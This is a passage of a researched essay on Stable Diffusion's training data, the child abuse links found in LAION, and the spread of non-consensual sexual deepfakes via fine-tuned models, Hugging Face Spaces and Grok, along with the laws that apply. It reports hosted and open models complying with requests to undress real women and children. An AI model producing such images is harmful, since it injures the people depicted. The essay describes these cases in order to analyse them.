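Hugging Face sponsored and hosted the dataset, and later hosted Stable Diffusion 1.5. Before Thiel's study, Margaret Mitchell, the company's chief ethics scientist, wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for abuse images in the data and had found none. After the study, the company said that it checks uploads for problems, but that a list of links to other sites is harder to check than a collection of pictures.

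The developers decided separately what to train on. LAION had marked the images that were probably pornographic, and the people who built the first versions, led by Esser at Runway and Rombach in Munich, could easily have left them out of the training data for the August release. That would also have removed most of the abuse images, since nearly all the matches LAION found when it later searched the whole dataset had high NSFW scores. For the same reason, the strict filter in version 2.0 must have excluded almost all of the known abuse images. This counts in favour of the filter, although Mostaque had defended it on other grounds.

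Stability AI provided money and computing power for both the dataset and the model. A spokesperson told 404 Media that Runway, not Stability AI, had released version 1.5. The spokesperson said Stability AI's own models were "trained on a filtered subset of that dataset" and then adjusted to reduce remaining problems. The company also filtered prompts and pictures on its own service. It told The Register that it had disagreed with Runway's decision to release version 1.5, but declined to say whether it had known about the abuse images.

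Runway did publish version 1.5, but this is only a limited defence for Stability AI. The version built on earlier ones that Stability AI had promoted, and the company at first claimed it as its intellectual property. A company can claim a model as its own and also object that someone else published it too early, but it then shares responsibility for the model's training data.

"Filtered subset" describes the data for version 2.0 well. Pictures for the August 2022 release were chosen mainly for their attractiveness, and Thiel says the training data for the first versions included the material marked as NSFW. The Register observed that the company did not say whether its portion contained abuse images.

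Spokespeople gave these replies, but Mostaque was still chief executive. His company had paid for a dataset whose makers warned against using it in products without curating it. He could be answerable for that choice without knowing about particular images.

### The dataset comes back, and version 1.5 disappears

LAION withdrew its datasets on December 19, 2023, the day before Stanford published. LAION (2023) said it had a "zero tolerance policy for illegal content" and was acting out of an abundance of caution. It later complained that it had heard about the study from a Bloomberg reporter one day earlier, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. The complaint seems reasonable, because researchers who find a security flaw normally warn the people who can fix it before they tell the press. The seven-month wait over the 2022 report may have given Stanford less reason to expect a quick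 response.

Thiel at first hoped to have the links to abuse images removed and the dataset restored. But anyone with an old copy could find those links by comparing it with the cleaned version. He came to think websites should stop offering the dataset for download.

On August 30, 2024, LAION published Re-LAION-5B in two versions. It had removed tens of millions of other entries along with the 2,236 links, so that comparing the old and new datasets would not identify those links. It also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children. Researchers had to give their affiliation to get access.

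According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel commended the improvements but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". He had told Hendrix months earlier that most of the harm was in the models. Cleaning the list does not change models already trained on it or remove old copies of the list. Thorn found one such copy still available on Hugging Face, which disabled access after Thorn reported it. Meanwhile, other researchers had built a successor, DataComp CommonPool, from the same web archive using many of the same steps.

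Stanford's report had recommended that distributors stop offering models based on version 1.5 where feasible, unless safety measures had been applied to them. Version 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for about eight more months. It disappeared from Runway's page there around the end of August 2024, after David Evan Harris and David Willner, who were writing an essay on the subject, contacted several of the organisations involved. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) cites a TechCrunch report that Runway removed it. Thorn considers that likely but unconfirmed, and reports that Hugging Face denied removing it.

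The removal came nearly two years after the model was published. Thorn saw no similar action on other sites that carried the model, such as GitHub and Civitai, a site where hobbyists share image models. Thiel estimated that thousands of models derived from 1.5 were circulating. Taking down the original made it slightly harder to find and signalled that a large host no longer offered it.

In April 2024, a month after Mostaque left, Stability AI was one of ten companies that signed child-safety principles drawn up by Thorn and All Tech Is Human. The principles' aims include making models less able to produce abuse images and limiting the spread of models that can. The commitments are voluntary, and Thorn says that accountability will require legislation. Civitai also signed, but Thorn later found Stable Diffusion 1.5 still available on Civitai.

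Outsiders now have less information to check such promises. In 2024, Stability AI described the training data for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large only as "a wide variety of data", including synthetic and filtered public data. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) suggests that scrutiny of LAION and of AI developers may have caused this secrecy. Thiel could do his study only because LAION had published its list, and he suspected that closed models had similar problems to varying degrees. This supports part of Mostaque's case for openness, but only for publishing training data, which a developer can do without openly releasing a model that produces abuse images.

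### Abuse images made with the models

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes the arrival of open-source image models in 2021 and 2022 as a "significant step-change" that enabled wider misuse. Thorn has tried to measure this misuse by sampling files shared in online communities dedicated to child sexual abuse. In June 2023, photorealistic AI-generated images made up less than 1 percent of the abuse files in its sample. In a later update the share was still around 1 percent, but the proportion of AI-generated images that looked photorealistic had risen from about 66 percent to 82.8 percent. Thorn says this matches what the Internet Watch Foundation found in 2024.

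The number may have risen even if the share was stable, because the total may have grown, and these communities are only part of the problem. Thiel knew of at least five cases in late 2023 in which people had apparently used models derived from Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of schoolchildren. Classmates made some of these images. Realistic fakes also make it harder for investigators to tell which pictures show a child who needs rescuing.

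Thorn's case study, which followed the August 2024 removal, reported that versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 further trained on adult pornography were still the most popular way to make child abuse images in dark-web abuse communities.

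## Fake sexual images of real people, from 2023 to 2026

In 2022, critics warned that people would use Stable Diffusion to make fake nudes of anyone they chose, but the critics had little evidence beyond anecdotes. Researchers have since measured parts of the problem. Much of their evidence concerns models that hobbyists have altered, because the original Stable Diffusion was fairly poor at drawing a specific person from a name alone.

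Hobbyists usually get around this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that takes little computing power, leaves the original model unchanged and produces a small add-on file. Someone who wants pictures of a certain actress can download the add-on for her and run it with a model they already have.

### The Oxford count

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, counted these add-ons and other altered models in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025). They collected every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, and classed them all as deepfake models because nearly all the ones they looked at were meant to produce realistic pictures of a real person. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of them, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. Some of the subjects were not celebrities in the ordinary sense, and one had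 fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. One user had uploaded 975 of the models, and about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one.

The researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names, dropped those that were rarely used, and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand. Flux is an open image model released in August 2024 by Black Forest Labs, a company founded by Rombach and other former Stability AI researchers. About 2,080 of the labelled models were made to depict an identifiable person, and 96 percent of those depicted women. The 96 percent figure covers only the hand-labelled group, but the rest were probably similar, since 97 of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models also depicted women.

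Of the deepfake models in the hand-labelled group, 1,271 were based on Flux and 810 on Stable Diffusion. The Flux models had 722,000 downloads on Civitai and the Stable Diffusion models 759,000, although Flux had been out for less than five months. Flux appears to have been overtaking the older model already, but the search method may have favoured it. The search would have missed models named only after the woman depicted, and uploaders may have been keener to put "Flux" in a title while it was new. It found 1,884 deepfake models on Civitai, a small fraction of the 34,439 total. Even at December 2024's rate of almost 2,400 uploads a month, five months would account for only about 12,000 models, so most of the total probably dates from before Flux, when Stable Diffusion was the obvious base.

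None of these figures measures how many pictures people made, since one download could lead to thousands of pictures or none. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not run any of the models, so they could not say how realistic or sexual the results were. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 percent of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" but under half a percent "nude" or "nsfw". They had a reason to avoid explicit tags, because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people but tolerated the models as long as the sample pictures were not sexual.

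The number of victims is just as uncertain, because one famous actress may be the subject of dozens of public models, and a woman whose former boyfriend trains a model of her at home isn't counted.

### From Civitai to Hugging Face

In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would remove all models depicting real people. The Oxford researchers welcomed this in a note added to their press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), and said the ban would cover every deepfake model they had studied. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the ban to pressure from payment processors and reports that users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy already prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people shown.

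Hugging Face also runs "Spaces", web pages where visitors can use a model in their browser. On July 28, 2026, WIRED reported that the site had a widespread problem with non-consensual deepfakes. The article drew on *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics.

Bouchaud and Semenzin collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task and used a language model to read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3 percent showed any sign of checking the finished picture, and none checked the request or the uploaded photograph. Because the code does not show whether the underlying model would itself refuse a request, they also tested the models behind nine top image-editing Spaces. Seven complied when asked, in six plain words, to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture.

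They also put up image-editing Spaces, which logged each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different submissions. Of these, 73 percent were sexual, and 83 percent of the sexual ones were requests to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photograph, who was nearly always a woman. About 50 requests concerned a minor.

The researchers call the 73 percent a lower bound because their Spaces advertised only image editing, not nudity, but that seems too confident. A user who got an error may have reworded the request and tried again, and people refused by other services may be unusually willing to try an unknown one. The researchers also could not tell how many of the photographs showed real people. Even so, the Spaces received some 650 attempts to undress or sexualise somebody in one week.

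Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers used, but said it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the platform. Senator Maggie Hassan repeated both statements in a letter asking the company to explain itself, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress. A week later, AI Forensics (2026) described a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and identifies those able to produce such images. The prototype suggests that Hugging Face could have found the worst apps, though it doesn't quite refute the company's claim, because testing an app once is easier than screening every request to 1.5 million of them. According to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026), France's High Commissioner for Children referred the findings to the European Commission, the police's reporting service and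 the media regulator.

### Whether Stable Diffusion still matters

Bouchaud and Semenzin do not name the nine models they tested, so their results do not show whether newer models have replaced Stable Diffusion. They also report that the few Spaces that check finished pictures mostly use the safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) provides better evidence. It covers 41 days of posts, from late January to early March 2026, on a 4chan board where users ask others to make sexual fakes. It identifies 24,105 such fakes, about a third of them videos. A commercial detector attributed 42.4 percent of the wholly synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3 percent to Flux. Wan, an open video model from Alibaba, accounted for 66.5 percent of the videos.

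The study covers only one forum, detectors make mistakes, and the researchers could not trace pictures in which someone had altered only part of a real photograph. But on this evidence, Stable Diffusion remained the leading source of still images more than three years after its release, while newer open models had become the main source of video.

Much of the family's share comes from SDXL, a larger version that Stability AI released in July 2023. It was used to make 36.4 percent of the celebrity images. When version 1.5 was criticized, Stability AI could point out that Runway had published it. The company can't say the same of SDXL, which it released itself while Mostaque was chief executive.

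In the same study, Cui and colleagues found that 55.8 percent of the fakes depicted people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7 percent in earlier research. They describe this as a shift from public figures to people in users' own social circles. Part of the difference surely comes from where researchers looked, since one of the main sites in earlier studies allowed only celebrities. But the AI Forensics experiment also suggests a shift, since only 3.6 percent of requests involved recognisable people. In 2022 most of the discussion was about famous people, but by 2026 a large share of the targets were women who were not public figures.

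### How far openness is to blame

One good reason to blame open release is that users control the safeguards. Wan's developers say they filtered inappropriate material out of its training data, much as Stability AI did for version 2.0, but users fine-tuned the model to restore what the filter had removed. This was close to a real-world test of Mostaque's 2022 approach, which failed at least on this forum.

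Once a model is published, nobody can withdraw it. Cui and colleagues found 1,451 openly pornographic fine-tuned models that forum users had shared, nearly all through a single archive site. Of the models on that site, 63 percent had disappeared from their original host at least once but were still available for download.

But hosted systems have produced such images too. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, runs on the company's own servers. In January 2026, users had it turn ordinary photographs of women into sexualised ones. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. That is about 270,000 a day, compared with fewer than 600 a day on the 4chan board. The comparison is rough, because one figure is an estimate for a whole service and "sexualised" covers more than nudity, but after Grok it is hard to argue that large-scale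 abuse requires open weights.

Companies that can block misuse of their services do not always do so. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation in June found explicit fakes of famous women still on xAI's platform, even though the company had promised to do better. Smaller companies also have a poor record. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) reported that, of 155 audited apps presented as ordinary face-swapping tools, 70 percent put a person's face on a nude body when asked.

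Defenders of Stable Diffusion can also point out that it did not create the problem, because deepfake pornography is older than the model. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* recounts that abusers had been putting prominent women's faces into pornographic videos for years before general-purpose models, in 2023, let anyone do this to any woman with a single photograph and no technical skill. This history is a weaker defense of openness, because some of the leading face-swapping software was open too.

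Openness therefore seems to be one of several causes, and not a necessary one. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) notes that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse plain requests to undress people. xAI could have made the same choice. When a hosted service fails, its operator can correct it, and a government can order the operator to do so. Nobody could do that for Stable Diffusion after its release in August 2022. Hugging Face Spaces fall in between, since many of the models are open but run on a company's servers, where leaving out a filter is somebody's decision.

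### Mostaque and Stability AI after 2022

Mostaque said less about sexual deepfakes after the argument over version 2.0 died down. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling on laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but the letter did not apply to image models already in circulation. When reporters asked about misuse or the training data that year, the company's spokespeople answered.

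Mostaque resigned as chief executive and left the board in March 2024. He said he was leaving because power in AI had become too concentrated, and nobody would beat "centralized AI" with more of it. The company was short of money at the time, and Rombach and other leading researchers had just left. Mostaque did not link his departure to misuse of the model at the time. He has since promoted decentralised AI and written about AI's effects on the economy, but does not appear to have publicly discussed fake sexual images again in 2025 or 2026. He has not withdrawn his 2022 defence or tried to reconcile it with the later evidence.

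In 2022 Mostaque told users who wanted NSFW pictures to make them on their own hardware. Since July 31, 2025, the acceptable-use policy of his former company, Stability AI, has prohibited sexually explicit content, including legal content that involves no real person. This policy is much broader than the 2022 licence, but the company is no better able to enforce it on private computers. People still running the early versions of Stable Diffusion also hold them under the old licence.

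### Where the law puts responsibility

Lawmakers have mostly aimed at the people who make or share the pictures, the websites that carry them, and tools built for abuse. The publisher of a general model such as Stable Diffusion usually falls outside all three groups.

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to distribute intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not cover creating or possessing the images, or supplying the software. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) compares the Act with several state laws that do cover tools. Texas prohibits AI systems developed or distributed with the "sole intent" of producing child abuse images or non-consensual sexual images, so the ban would not apply to a model that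 also has ordinary uses. Minnesota's measure prohibits the owner of a service from letting users digitally undress identifiable people, whatever the service was built for. But it exempts services that demand real technical skill from the user, so it seems much more likely to apply to a website where users upload a photo than to a file of model weights.

England and Wales go further by making it an offence to create intimate images of adults without their consent, as well as to share them. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds offences for image generators made to produce child abuse images or non-consensual intimate images. For child abuse images, these cover creating, possessing and distributing the generator. A generator is covered only if somebody made it for abuse, not merely because it can produce such images. Stability AI therefore seems safe in publishing a general model, but a person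 who fine-tunes that model to make abuse images does not. Mai and colleagues know of no prosecutions yet, and expect courts to have trouble inferring intention when a model is found on a seized computer without prompts or pictures.

They also raise the possibility that existing offences might apply to the model itself, which could affect publishers more seriously. Guidance in both countries treats data that somebody can convert into an image as equivalent to the image, a rule meant for things like zip files, and model weights might count as such data. This seems implausible for a general model, because researchers who tried to recover training pictures from an image model got only 109 near copies from 350,000 of the most duplicated examples.

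The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps has the best chance of applying to a general model. As Bouchaud and Semenzin describe it, the ban covers AI systems designed to create sexual images of people without their consent, and also systems that lack reasonable safeguards against it. Stable Diffusion was not designed for that purpose, but the second part could apply to general-purpose products, most obviously an image-editing website with no filter. It is unclear whether the ban applies to someone who publishes only the weights. Regulators would have to decide whether a downloadable file is a "system" and whether a safeguard that any user can remove is reasonable. The European Parliament approved the ban in June 2026, to take effect on December 2, so regulators have had little time to settle either question.
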